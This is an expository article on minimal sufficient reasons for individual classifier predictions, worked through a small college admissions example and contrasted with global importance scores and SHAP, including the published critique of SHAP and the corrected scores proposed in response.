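# Minimal sufficient reasons for a single prediction: how they differ from global feature importance, and when they are unique

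## Sufficient reasons for one decision, in a worked example

A minimal sufficient reason explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It is a set of the individual's feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take, and dropping any value from the set breaks that guarantee. Suppose a bank's model rejects everyone who has neither a job nor a house, but accepts some jobless homeowners and some tenants with jobs. For an applicant with neither, "no job and no house" is a minimal sufficient reason for the rejection, whatever else is on the form. Global feature importance instead measures how heavily the model relies on each feature on average over many people. A single prediction can have more than one minimal sufficient reason, because different sets of the individual's values can each guarantee the same output.

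A *classifier* is a function that takes a description of an individual and returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "admit" or "reject". Its input variables are called *features*. An *instance* is one complete set of feature values, such as one person's completed form, and a *decision* is the classifier's output for that instance. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses these terms for classifiers whose features and outputs each have two values. Sufficient reasons depend only on the output the classifier gives for each input, so a neural network and a hand-written rule that agree on every possible input have the same sufficient reasons.

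A sufficient reason identifies which of this person's values were enough to force the outcome. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary journal whose software accepts and rejects papers. An author who asks why a paper was rejected might be told that the software rejects every paper of more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else the paper contains. This is a sufficient reason. The author might instead be told that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. That helps the author change the outcome but doesn't explain what forced it.

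### The admissions classifier

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses a college admissions classifier small enough to check by hand. It has four features, each positive or negative: work experience (W), being a first-time applicant (F), passing the entrance exam (E), and grades that meet the college's expectation (G).

The model is a naive Bayes classifier. It starts from a prior probability of 0.30 that an applicant belongs in the "admit" class and updates it on each feature in turn, treating the features as independent within each class. Every feature has two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of "reject" applicants who have the feature, and the false negative rate is the share of "admit" applicants who lack it. The classifier admits an applicant when the updated probability is at least 0.50.

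The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, and each feature value multiplies them by a fixed factor. For instance, positive work experience multiplies them by (1 − 0.04)/0.10 = 9.6, and its absence multiplies them by 0.04/(1 − 0.10) = 0.044.

| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate | Multiplier if positive | Multiplier if negative |
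|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.10 | 0.04 | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 0.71 |
| G | 0.11 | 0.03 | 8.82 | 0.034 |

An applicant with work experience and good grades who has applied before and failed the exam ends up with odds of 0.43 × 9.6 × 0.375 × 0.71 × 8.82, or about 9.6, which is a probability of 0.906. The classifier admits this person. Four features with two values each give sixteen possible profiles, and the same calculation settles all of them:

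| Profile (W F E G) | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 0.9971 | admit |
| + + − + | 0.9890 | admit |
| + − + + | 0.9732 | admit |
| + − − + | 0.9057 | admit |
| − + + + | 0.6105 | admit |
| + + + − | 0.5642 | admit |
| − + − + | 0.2933 | reject |
| + + − − | 0.2552 | reject |
| − − + + | 0.1438 | reject |
| + − + − | 0.1218 | reject |
| − − − + | 0.0426 | reject |
| + − − − | 0.0354 | reject |
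| − + + − | 0.0060 | reject |
| − + − − | 0.0016 | reject |
| − − + − | 0.0006 | reject |
| − − − − | 0.0002 | reject |

The classifier admits a profile exactly when W and G are both positive, or W, F and E are all positive, or F, E and G are all positive. Six of the sixteen profiles meet this rule. The pair W and G accounts for four of them, and each triple adds one more. The classifier is *monotone*, meaning that changing any feature from negative to positive never turns an admission into a rejection, because the multiplier for every positive value raises the odds and the multiplier for every negative value lowers them.

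### Sufficient sets and sufficient reasons

Three applicants are the test cases. Ines has every feature positive, and the classifier admits her with a probability of 0.9971. Tom lacks only work experience, and the classifier admits him with a probability of 0.6105. Rosa has every feature negative, and the classifier rejects her.

A *sufficient set* for a decision is a set of features that, held at the individual's values, fixes the output whatever the other features are. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, write the condition for a classifier $f$, an individual $x$ and a set of features $S$ as

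$$f(x_S; z_{\bar{S}}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where the input on the left takes its values for the features in $S$ from $x$ and all its other values from $z$. For Ines, {W, G} passes. Four profiles in the table have both W and G positive, their probabilities run from 0.9057 to 0.9971, and the classifier admits all four. The larger set {W, F, G} passes as well, because holding more features fixed only leaves fewer profiles to check. It carries a surplus feature, though, since F does no work in it. Ines has six sufficient sets in all, among them the full set of four features, which is trivially sufficient for anybody.

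A *sufficient reason* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. {W, G} qualifies because neither feature is sufficient alone. W alone allows the profile + − − −, which the classifier rejects at 0.0354, and G alone allows − − − +, which it rejects at 0.0426. For larger sets, too, it is enough to check the removal of one feature at a time, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so if any smaller subset were sufficient, some subset missing only one feature would be too. A set of ten features therefore needs ten checks instead of one for each of its 1,023 proper subsets.

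Ines has two more sufficient reasons, {W, F, E} and {F, E, G}. With W, F and E held positive, only her grades can vary, and the classifier admits her at 0.5642 even if they are poor. With F, E and G held positive, only her work experience can vary, and the worst case is Tom's profile, which is admitted at 0.6105. Both sets are minimal because removing any feature from either one allows a profile that the classifier rejects. Her work experience and grades were therefore enough to get Ines in, but so were her exam, grades and status as a first-time applicant.

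Tom has one sufficient reason, {F, E, G}. His lack of work experience cannot help guarantee admission, and the other three features guarantee it only together.

Rosa's reasons consist of negative values, since what needs explaining is a rejection. Because of monotonicity, a set of negative values is sufficient if the applicant is still rejected when every other feature is positive. With W and F held negative, this best case is − − + +, which scores 0.1438, so {W, F} is sufficient. So are {W, E} (0.2933), {W, G} (0.0060), {F, G} (0.1218) and {E, G} (0.2552). The remaining pair, {F, E}, is not sufficient, because an applicant who has applied before and failed the exam can still get in on work experience and grades. No single negative value is sufficient, since all four profiles with exactly one minus sign lead to admission. Every larger set contains one of the five sufficient pairs and so is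 not minimal, which means Rosa has exactly five sufficient reasons.

Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision of this kind has at least one sufficient reason. The full set of features is always sufficient, and removing unnecessary features until all that remain are needed leaves a sufficient reason. For a classifier that gives everyone the same output, that reason is the empty set. The guarantee depends on the input being a fixed list of features, as in the four-column table of applicants. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that it can fail for texts and graphs when an explanation has to be a piece of the input, because one input may then be part of another that has a different label. In their example, a review that consists of the word "great" is also part of "not great", so even quoting the whole review does not guarantee a positive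 label. They found overlaps of this sort in nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and sentiment.

An individual's *smallest sufficient reasons* are the sufficient reasons with the fewest features. Ines has one, {W, G}. Rosa's five reasons have two features each, so all five are smallest. Tom has only one reason, so it is his smallest, although it is longer than any of Rosa's. Choosing the smallest reason makes sense for a reader with little time, but the longer reasons carry information too. Ines can learn from {W, F, E}, but not from {W, G}, that she would have got in with bad grades.

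### Necessary, relevant and irrelevant features

Huang and colleagues define a feature as *necessary* if it occurs in every sufficient reason for a decision, *relevant* if it occurs in at least one, and *irrelevant* if it occurs in none. For Tom, F, E and G are necessary and W is irrelevant. For Ines, all four features are relevant and none is necessary, so she could lose any one of her four advantages and still get in. The same is true of Rosa's four features, so the classifier would still reject her whichever one she improved.

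Work experience (W) is irrelevant to Tom's admission only in the narrow sense that no sufficient reason for admitting him includes his value of W, so he would have been admitted with or without it. The classifier does use W, since Tom's lack of work experience alone accounts for the difference between his 0.6105 and Ines's 0.9971.

When features have two values, changing one necessary feature and nothing else always flips the decision, as Darwiche and Hirth prove. Tom would lose his place if he had applied before (0.1438), failed the exam (0.2933) or had poor grades (0.0060). Changing two necessary features at once may not flip the decision. Their example is a classifier that answers yes when Z is positive and X and Y agree with each other. If all three are positive, the only sufficient reason is {X, Y, Z}, so all three features are necessary, and flipping X alone produces a no. Flipping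 both X and Y restores the yes, but for a different reason, in which X and Y are negative. This could not happen in Tom's case because his classifier is monotone, so losing a second advantage never reverses the effect of losing the first.

### Contrastive sets

A *contrastive set* is a set of features whose values can be changed to flip the decision while all other features stay the same. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) presents sufficient reasons as answers to "why this outcome?" and irreducible contrastive sets as answers to "why not another one?". A loan example from *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) illustrates both. The classifier accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or own their home. Alice has a job, rents, and is not male, so it rejects her. The sufficient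 reason is that she is not male and does not own her home. Gender alone is a contrastive set, because changing only that value would get her the loan.

Here are the three college applicants, with only those contrastive sets from which no feature can go:

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Necessary features | Irreducible contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (+ + + +) | admit | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} | none | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G}, {E, G} |
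| Tom (− + + +) | admit | {F, E, G} | F, E, G | {F}, {E}, {G} |
| Rosa (− − − −) | reject | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G}, {E, G} | none | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} |

In each row, every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If a contrastive set shared no feature with a sufficient reason, changing the set would flip the decision while the reason's values stayed the same, which is impossible because those values guarantee the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues prove the stronger result that the two collections determine each other. The sufficient reasons are exactly the irreducible sets that share a feature with every contrastive set, and the irreducible contrastive sets are exactly the irreducible sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason.

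The entries for Ines and Rosa are mirror images because of monotonicity and their opposite profiles. Making Ines's W and F negative gives the same profile, − − + +, as keeping Rosa's W and F negative and making everything else positive. A set of letters therefore means little unless it is labeled as a sufficient reason or a contrastive set. For Ines, {W, G} is both, because having the two was enough to get her in and losing both would have kept her out.

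### Where the idea comes from, and what papers call it

The underlying notion is the *prime implicant*, which Quine (1952) defined in *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions* while looking for a practical mechanical way to reduce a logical formula to its simplest equivalent. The problem mattered to engineers because a simpler formula meant a simpler electric circuit. A prime implicant of a formula is a conjunction of variables, some perhaps negated, that implies the formula and contains no shorter conjunction that also implies it. The prime implicants of the admission rule are "W and G", "W and F and E" and "F and E and G". To explain a rejection, we need the prime implicants of the opposite rule, which is true of everyone the classifier rejects. These are Rosa's five pairs of negative values.

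Shih and colleagues used this to explain individual decisions in 2018. Their *PI-explanations* are the prime implicants that match the individual. Ines matches all three for admission, and Tom matches only one. Later that year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, arrived at the same explanations through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Here the observation is the prediction and the candidate hypotheses are the individual's feature values, hence the name *abductive explanation*, often shortened to AXp. Darwiche and Hirth renamed the PI-explanation a *sufficient reason* in 2020, and Darwiche (2020) explains in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* that the new name was meant to distinguish it from other types of reasons.

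Darwiche and Hirth use the same four letters for a different admissions classifier. It admits applicants who passed the exam and also have good grades, have work experience or have applied before, so being a first-time applicant counts against a candidate. Because a sufficient reason depends on the classifier as well as the person, F is necessary for Tom's profile under the classifier of Shih and colleagues but irrelevant under this one, where the only sufficient reason is {E, G}.

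The word "minimal" is more confusing because papers use it to mean both "irreducible" (nothing can be dropped) and "smallest" (no other reason has fewer features). Shih and colleagues use both senses. Their formal definition requires irreducibility, and their table lists reasons of two and of three features for Ines's profile, but their introduction refers to "the smallest subset of features". Their conclusion states that for monotone classifiers, PI-explanations coincide with minimum-cardinality explanations, a second type they propose. For an admitted applicant, a minimum-cardinality explanation consists of the fewest positive features that would still have secured the place. However, the theorem behind this claim covers only the shortest PI-explanations. {W, F, E}, for example, is a PI-explanation for Ines but has no minimum-cardinality counterpart.

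More careful authors use separate terms. Ignatiev and colleagues distinguished "subset-minimal" from "cardinality-minimal" explanations in 2018, and *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) reserves "minimum-size abductive explanation" for the smallest. *ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms: a "weak abductive explanation" may contain surplus features, an "abductive explanation" is irreducible, and a "minimum abductive explanation" is smallest. The meaning of "sufficient reason" also varies. Barceló and colleagues, like Bassan and colleagues, apply it to any sufficient set, so an individual's complete list of values always counts as one.

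The difference between smallest and irreducible reasons matters most for claims about uniqueness. Ines has exactly one smallest sufficient reason, {W, G}, but {W, F, E} and {F, E, G} are irreducible too. Calling {W, G} "the unique minimal explanation" is therefore correct if "minimal" means smallest, but false if it means irreducible.

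## What importance scores measure and where they differ from reasons for one decision

A sufficient reason explains the decision about one applicant. The importance chart that usually accompanies a machine-learning model instead gives each feature a *global importance score*, a single number averaged over many people. Work experience and grades rank highest on most such scores for the admissions classifier, although Tom's admission didn't depend on work experience.

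To compute the scores by hand, suppose that all sixteen profiles are equally common, and count an admission as 1 and a rejection as 0. Some scores depend on the model's errors, so they also need a correct answer for each person. Here we use the classifier's own decisions as the correct answers, so it starts with no errors.

### Four global scores

*Permutation importance* is the rise in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one column of the data. After the shuffle, each person has somebody else's value for that feature and their own values for all the others:

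$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(x^{(j)}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(y, f(x))\big]$$

Here $L$ is the error, $y$ is the correct answer and $x^{(j)}$ is the person's profile with feature $j$ shuffled. Changing W alone flips the decision for eight of the sixteen profiles. A shuffled value differs from the original half the time, so the error rate rises from 0 to ½ × 8/16 = 0.25. The same holds for G. Changing either F or E alone flips the decision for only four profiles, so each scores 0.125.

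*Impurity decrease* applies only to decision trees and to forests built from them. A tree divides people into groups by testing one feature at a time. The Gini impurity of a group is $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the group that the college admits. It is the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. Each test lowers the average impurity, and a feature's score is the sum of the reductions from all its tests, weighted by the share of people who reach each test. A tree that tests W, G, F and E in that order, and stops as soon as the decision is settled, makes the same decisions as the admissions classifier. Its scores are 0.125 for W, 0.156 for G, 0.063 for F and 0.125 for E. The classifier treats F and E alike, but E scores twice as much because the tree tests it last, when either result settles the decision. Testing E before F would swap their scores without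 changing any decision. Impurity decrease therefore depends on how the tree is built as well as on what it decides.

The other two scores use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In explanations the players are the features, and a *characteristic function* $v$ gives the worth of each set of them. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features can join:

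$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

In *SAGE*, which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2020, $v(S)$ is how much knowing the features in $S$ reduces the model's average error, compared with knowing nothing. A *SHAP score* instead explains the model's output for one person. In Lundberg and Lee's 2017 version, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the features in $S$ have that person's values. Analysts average the absolute values of these scores over people to get a global score, the *mean absolute SHAP score*.

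| Feature | Profiles whose decision flips | Permutation importance | Impurity decrease (tree above) | SAGE (squared error) | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 8 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.25 |
| F | 4 of 16 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.033 | 0.125 |
| E | 4 of 16 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0.125 |
| G | 8 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.085 | 0.25 |

Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP agree exactly because the classifier is monotone and the profiles are equally common, but in general they differ. SAGE and permutation importance measure how much a feature improves the model's accuracy, while mean absolute SHAP measures how much it moves the output, whether or not that improves accuracy. If a model relies heavily on a useless feature, that feature can have a high mean absolute SHAP score and a SAGE score of zero or less.

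### A reversed ranking

Apart from the quirk in the tree, the scores rank W and G highest and F and E lowest. But Tom's only sufficient reason is {F, E, G}, so F and E are both necessary for his admission, and W, which ties for first place, is irrelevant to it.

The count of flipped decisions already includes Tom's case, so there is no contradiction. F is decisive for the four profiles with an exam pass and either work experience or good grades, but not both. Tom's profile is one of these. It is also one of the four for which E is decisive, but not one of the eight for which W is. Averaging over the sixteen profiles preserves the number of profiles in each group, but not which profiles they are.

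The importance score also doesn't show how features combine. F secures a place only together with E and either W or G, and a single number for F can't express that condition. The score omits the direction of the effect too, since shuffling F makes some applicants lose their places and others gain them, and both changes count as errors.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* that their notion of relevance applies to the explanation of a single instance, so a feature may be relevant for one positive instance and irrelevant for another. W is relevant for Ines and irrelevant for Tom, although the classifier admits both. Even an accurate global ranking can't show this difference.

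### SHAP scores for a single decision

SHAP scores seem to avoid the problem because they start from one person. Tom's score for W comes from eight comparisons, one for each set of other features that might already be known. Each compares the share of matching profiles that the classifier admits before and after we learn that Tom has no work experience:

| Already known about Tom | Share admitted before | Share admitted after | Change | Weight |
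|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.25 | 1/4 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
| G | 0.625 | 0.25 | −0.375 | 1/12 |
| F, E | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
| F, G | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
| E, G | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1/12 |
| F, E, G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is −0.198, so W has a clearly negative score even though it is irrelevant. The same procedure gives 0.260 for F, 0.260 for E and 0.302 for G. Relevance and SHAP differ here because W's whole score comes from the first seven rows, where the known features don't yet guarantee the outcome. In the last row, where F, E and G are known, W makes no difference. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes the general point that a feature adds nothing to a set that is already sufficient, so a nonzero SHAP score can only come from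 insufficient sets.

An irrelevant feature can have a larger absolute score than a relevant one, although Tom's has the smallest of the four. A fourth applicant, Omar, has work experience and nothing else in his favor. The classifier rejects him, and his sufficient reasons are {F, G} and {E, G}, so W is irrelevant. His SHAP scores are 0.135 for W, −0.073 for F, −0.073 for E and −0.365 for G. Charts often rank features by absolute score, which would put W ahead of F and E, both of which are relevant.

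The scores also change with the population. If the features are independent and the share of applicants with work experience is $p$, Tom's score for W is −0.396$p$. With $p$ = 0.1 it is −0.040. With $p$ = 0.9 it is −0.356, larger in size than the scores for G (0.310), F (0.235) and E (0.235). The irrelevant feature W then ranks first, although the classifier, Tom's form and his sufficient reason {F, E, G} are the same for every $p$.

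In practice, scores also vary because they can rarely be computed exactly. With $p$ features there are $2^p$ sets to average over, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. The SHAP software estimates the scores from a sample, filling in the unknown features from a background dataset. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how repeated runs with different background data can give different explanations of the same prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the software's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 instances from six datasets, and the two matched completely in 113 cases (3.5%). Better software could reduce these estimation errors, which don't affect Tom's −0.198 because that value is exact.

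### The case against SHAP

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact SHAP scores are misleading. They expect a measure of importance to give every irrelevant feature a score of zero and every relevant feature a nonzero score, but SHAP violates both conditions.

Their smallest example has three features with values 0 and 1. The first feature is a switch. If it is 1, the output equals the second feature, and if it is 0, the output equals the third. When the input is (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and the only sufficient reason consists of the first two features. The third is irrelevant because the output doesn't depend on it when the switch is 1, but its SHAP score is 1/8. When the input is (1, 1, 1), the output is 1 and there are two sufficient reasons, the first and second features together and the second and third together. Every feature is now relevant, yet the switch has a SHAP score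 of 0. Learning its value raises the expected output if only the second feature is known and lowers it by the same amount if only the third is known, so these contributions cancel.

To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four two-valued features, with all sixteen inputs for each. They counted a function as affected if the problem arose for at least one input:

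| Problem | Functions affected | Occurrences among 1,048,544 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 781,696 (75%) |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 (10%) |
| The same, with both scores of the same sign | 11.65% | 11,776 (1.1%) |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 43,008 (4.1%) |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 1,664 (0.2%) |

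The percentages of functions look worse than the percentages of inputs because a function is counted as bad if even one of its sixteen inputs is. The census also gives equal weight to every possible function, including many that training on real data would never produce. Still, the admissions classifier isn't unusual, and it has nonzero scores for irrelevant features in fourteen of its sixteen profiles and reversed rankings in two.

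The rarest problem in the table has a simple example. The output is 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The last three features form the only sufficient reason, and each scores −0.120. The first feature is irrelevant but scores 0.172. One could object that the opposite signs already show that the first feature pushed the output toward 1. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that it had no part in setting the output to 0 and would have no part in changing it. That is true of the irreducible changes that flip the decision, but the positive score does reflect the fact that the output could never be 1 if the first feature were 1. The third row of the table also gives the objection some support, because nine in ten reversals disappear when the two features must have scores of the same sign.

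Later papers extended the argument. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the suggestion that the definition of relevance is to blame by arguing that the conclusions still hold when only the smallest sufficient reasons are counted. The critics also point to changes that flip the decision, since an irrelevant feature never occurs in an irreducible contrastive set. For example, Omar's irreducible sets are {G} and {F, E}, and neither contains W.

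The problem also occurs in regression models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two features that predicts 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise it predicts 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the prediction, but its SHAP score is 0, while the second scores 0.25. The paper gives similar examples in which the output varies continuously with the inputs. It concludes that researchers should reassess the main findings of the many studies that rely on SHAP.

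### Corrected scores

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem more specifically to the characteristic function, $v$, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position. On this view, Shapley's formula can stay, but $v(S)$ should be 1 if $S$ is a sufficient set for the person's decision and 0 if it isn't. A feature then gets credit only in the orders where adding it turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one.

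Tom's prediction is guaranteed once F, E and G have all been added. Each is the last of the three to be added in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3, and W scores 0.

| Applicant | Score | W | F | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom (− + + +), admitted | SHAP | −0.198 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.302 |
| | corrected | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ines (+ + + +), admitted | SHAP | 0.198 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.198 |
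| | corrected | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Omar (+ − − −), rejected | SHAP | 0.135 | −0.073 | −0.073 | −0.365 |
| | corrected | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, and that contrastive sets lead to the same scores as sufficient sets. Rosa's corrected scores are therefore the same as Ines's, because the sufficient reasons of one are the irreducible contrastive sets of the other. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) build scores by counting the sufficient reasons that contain each feature.

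Corrected scores are never negative, so Omar's chart no longer shows that his work experience counted in his favor. They are also harder to compute. Exact SHAP scores can be computed efficiently for certain logical circuits that represent classifiers, but Létoffé and colleagues show that the corrected scores are NP-hard to compute. Their tool, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so a set may pass even if an input outside the sample would break the guarantee.

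A smaller fix keeps the SHAP software but replaces the model's output with a 1 for every input in the same class as the person and a 0 for every other input. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six decision trees with more than two classes, taken from earlier papers criticizing SHAP. The number of cases in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one fell from 43 to none. The fix doesn't change Tom's scores, though, because the admissions classifier has only two classes. For an admitted applicant, the new target is identical to the old one, so W keeps its score of −0.198.

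In their 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, but that description fits the digit result better than the iris result. The comparison shows that the choice of characteristic function matters in practice, but it can't show which ranking is better, since each tool estimates a different quantity.

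### Whether SHAP is an answer to another question

Defenders of SHAP can accept every calculation above and deny that any of them reveals a mistake. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) notes that SHAP scores always add up to the person's output minus a constant baseline. Tom's scores therefore divide up the difference of 0.625 between his output of 1 and the average output of 0.375. On this reading, the negative score for W is right. The classifier admits five of the eight profiles with work experience and only one of the eight without it, so Tom's lack of experience counted against him, and he got in because his other features outweighed it.

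"W is irrelevant" is true of the decision Tom received, but it leaves out that his admission was more fragile than Ines's and that work experience would have made it safer.

Much of the dispute is about what "influence" means. Under one of the Shapley value's axioms, a player who never changes the worth of any set gets a score of zero. Early advocates of the method explained this as a guarantee that features with no influence on the prediction receive no credit, and Huang and Marques-Silva judge the method by that guarantee. They take a feature to have no influence if it belongs to no sufficient reason, whereas the axiom requires that learning the feature's value never changes the expected output. W does not meet the axiom's condition in seven of the eight rows of Tom's table. Biradar and colleagues write that SHAP violates the "Null Feature" property, but they define that property in terms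 of sufficient reasons, and SHAP does satisfy the original axiom.

SHAP scores are also more closely related to sufficient reasons than the criticism of SHAP suggests. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reports an earlier result by Watson and colleagues that each term in the sum for a SHAP score measures a feature's sufficiency relative to one particular subset. SHAP averages these degrees of sufficiency, while the corrected scores count only the cases where adding the feature makes a subset fully sufficient. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how to assign responsibility for the answers to database queries, responds to the criticism by suggesting other measures based on the Shapley value as possible replacements for SHAP.

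The reply rebuts the charge that nonzero scores for irrelevant features are errors, but it is weaker for the switch that scored exactly zero. That score is correct as an average, but it doesn't mean that the switch played no part, because setting the switch to 0 changes which feature controls the output. The critics' examples are therefore good grounds for not reading a SHAP chart as a list of the features a decision was based on, though they don't show that the chart is uninformative.

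Reading a score as a comparison with the average still leaves a choice, because the average depends on how one fills in the unknown features. Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for drawing the unknown values without regard to the known ones. The original SHAP paper treated that only as an approximation to drawing them from people who share the known values. The two methods agree when the features are independent, as they are in Tom's table.

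### Limits on all methods of attribution

SHAP and similar methods have a limit that holds whatever one thinks of relevance. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that a feature's score may give no information about how the model behaves near the person in question. The theorem covers every method, including SHAP, that is both *complete*, meaning that the scores sum to the output minus a baseline, and *linear*, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. If the class of possible models is rich enough, then for any score and any way the output might respond to small changes in the feature, the class contains a model with exactly that score and that response.

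The two-feature model from Létoffé and colleagues illustrates this. Its first feature scores 0 although any change to that feature alters the prediction, and the feature would also score 0 in a model that ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse, where a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better outcome. A feature can have the same score in a model whose output rises with it and in one whose output falls, so someone who has only the score can do no better than guess. A sufficient reason does guarantee the same decision for everyone who shares the feature values in it, but reversing a rejection requires a contrastive set.

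*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The proof assumes only the *Rashomon property*, the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently. If two features carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model changes from run to run, and a stable one must misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked. The effect is extreme for lasso, a regression method that tends to keep one of two similar features and drop the other, so the ratio between their scores can be infinite. Sufficient reasons also describe one trained model, so they may change when another model replaces it.

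### When a global score is the right tool

Importance scores suit questions about averages, such as whether the college's entrance exam is worth the expense. The permutation importance of E is 0.125, so scrambling the exam results would change one decision in eight on average. Recording everyone as having failed would also change the decision for two of the sixteen profiles, both from admission to rejection. A list of sufficient reasons for individual applicants would be an indirect way to learn this. But Tom's profile is one of the two, so he would lose his place even if the college found the overall effect tolerable.

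Scores that measure accuracy, computed on data the model hasn't seen in training, are the natural choice for deciding which data to collect. SAGE has an advantage over permutation importance when two features overlap. Shuffling one of them may reduce accuracy only slightly because the other still supplies the information, so both can look dispensable when only one is. Neither score measures how well a new model would do without the feature, which the college could find out only by training one.

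Mean absolute SHAP is better for an auditor who wants to know what an existing model uses rather than what makes it accurate. A high score for age or race is a good reason to investigate, but a low score doesn't rule out a problem, because a feature that decides the outcome for one person in a thousand barely changes an average over everyone. The auditor needs a global sufficient set that excludes the feature to show that it affects nobody, and needs the sufficient reasons for a particular complainant's decision to show that it didn't matter in that case.

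## Deciding how freely the other features may vary

A sufficient reason protects a decision against changes in the other features, so its content depends on which changes count. Up to this point the other features could take every combination of values. Researchers also use weaker tests. Some rule out combinations that cannot occur, some allow only small changes, some accept a guarantee that holds most of the time, and some replace the other features with a neutral filler called a *mask*. For the admissions classifier, each test gives different minimal sets:

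| What the other features may do | Ines (+ + + +) | Tom (− + + +) |
|---|---|---|
| take every combination of values | {W, G}, {W, F, E}, {F, E, G} | {F, E, G} |
| take every combination in which good grades come with an exam pass | {W, G}, {F, G}, {W, F, E} | {F, G} |
| change in at most one place | the empty set | {F, E, G} |
| vary at random, with at least 70% of draws leading to admission | all six pairs | {F, E}, {F, G}, {E, G} |
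| go missing | {W}, {F}, {E}, {G} | {F}, {E}, {G} |

Tom has one minimal set under each of the first three tests and three under each of the other two. Calling his explanation unique therefore means little without naming the test.

### Every combination of values

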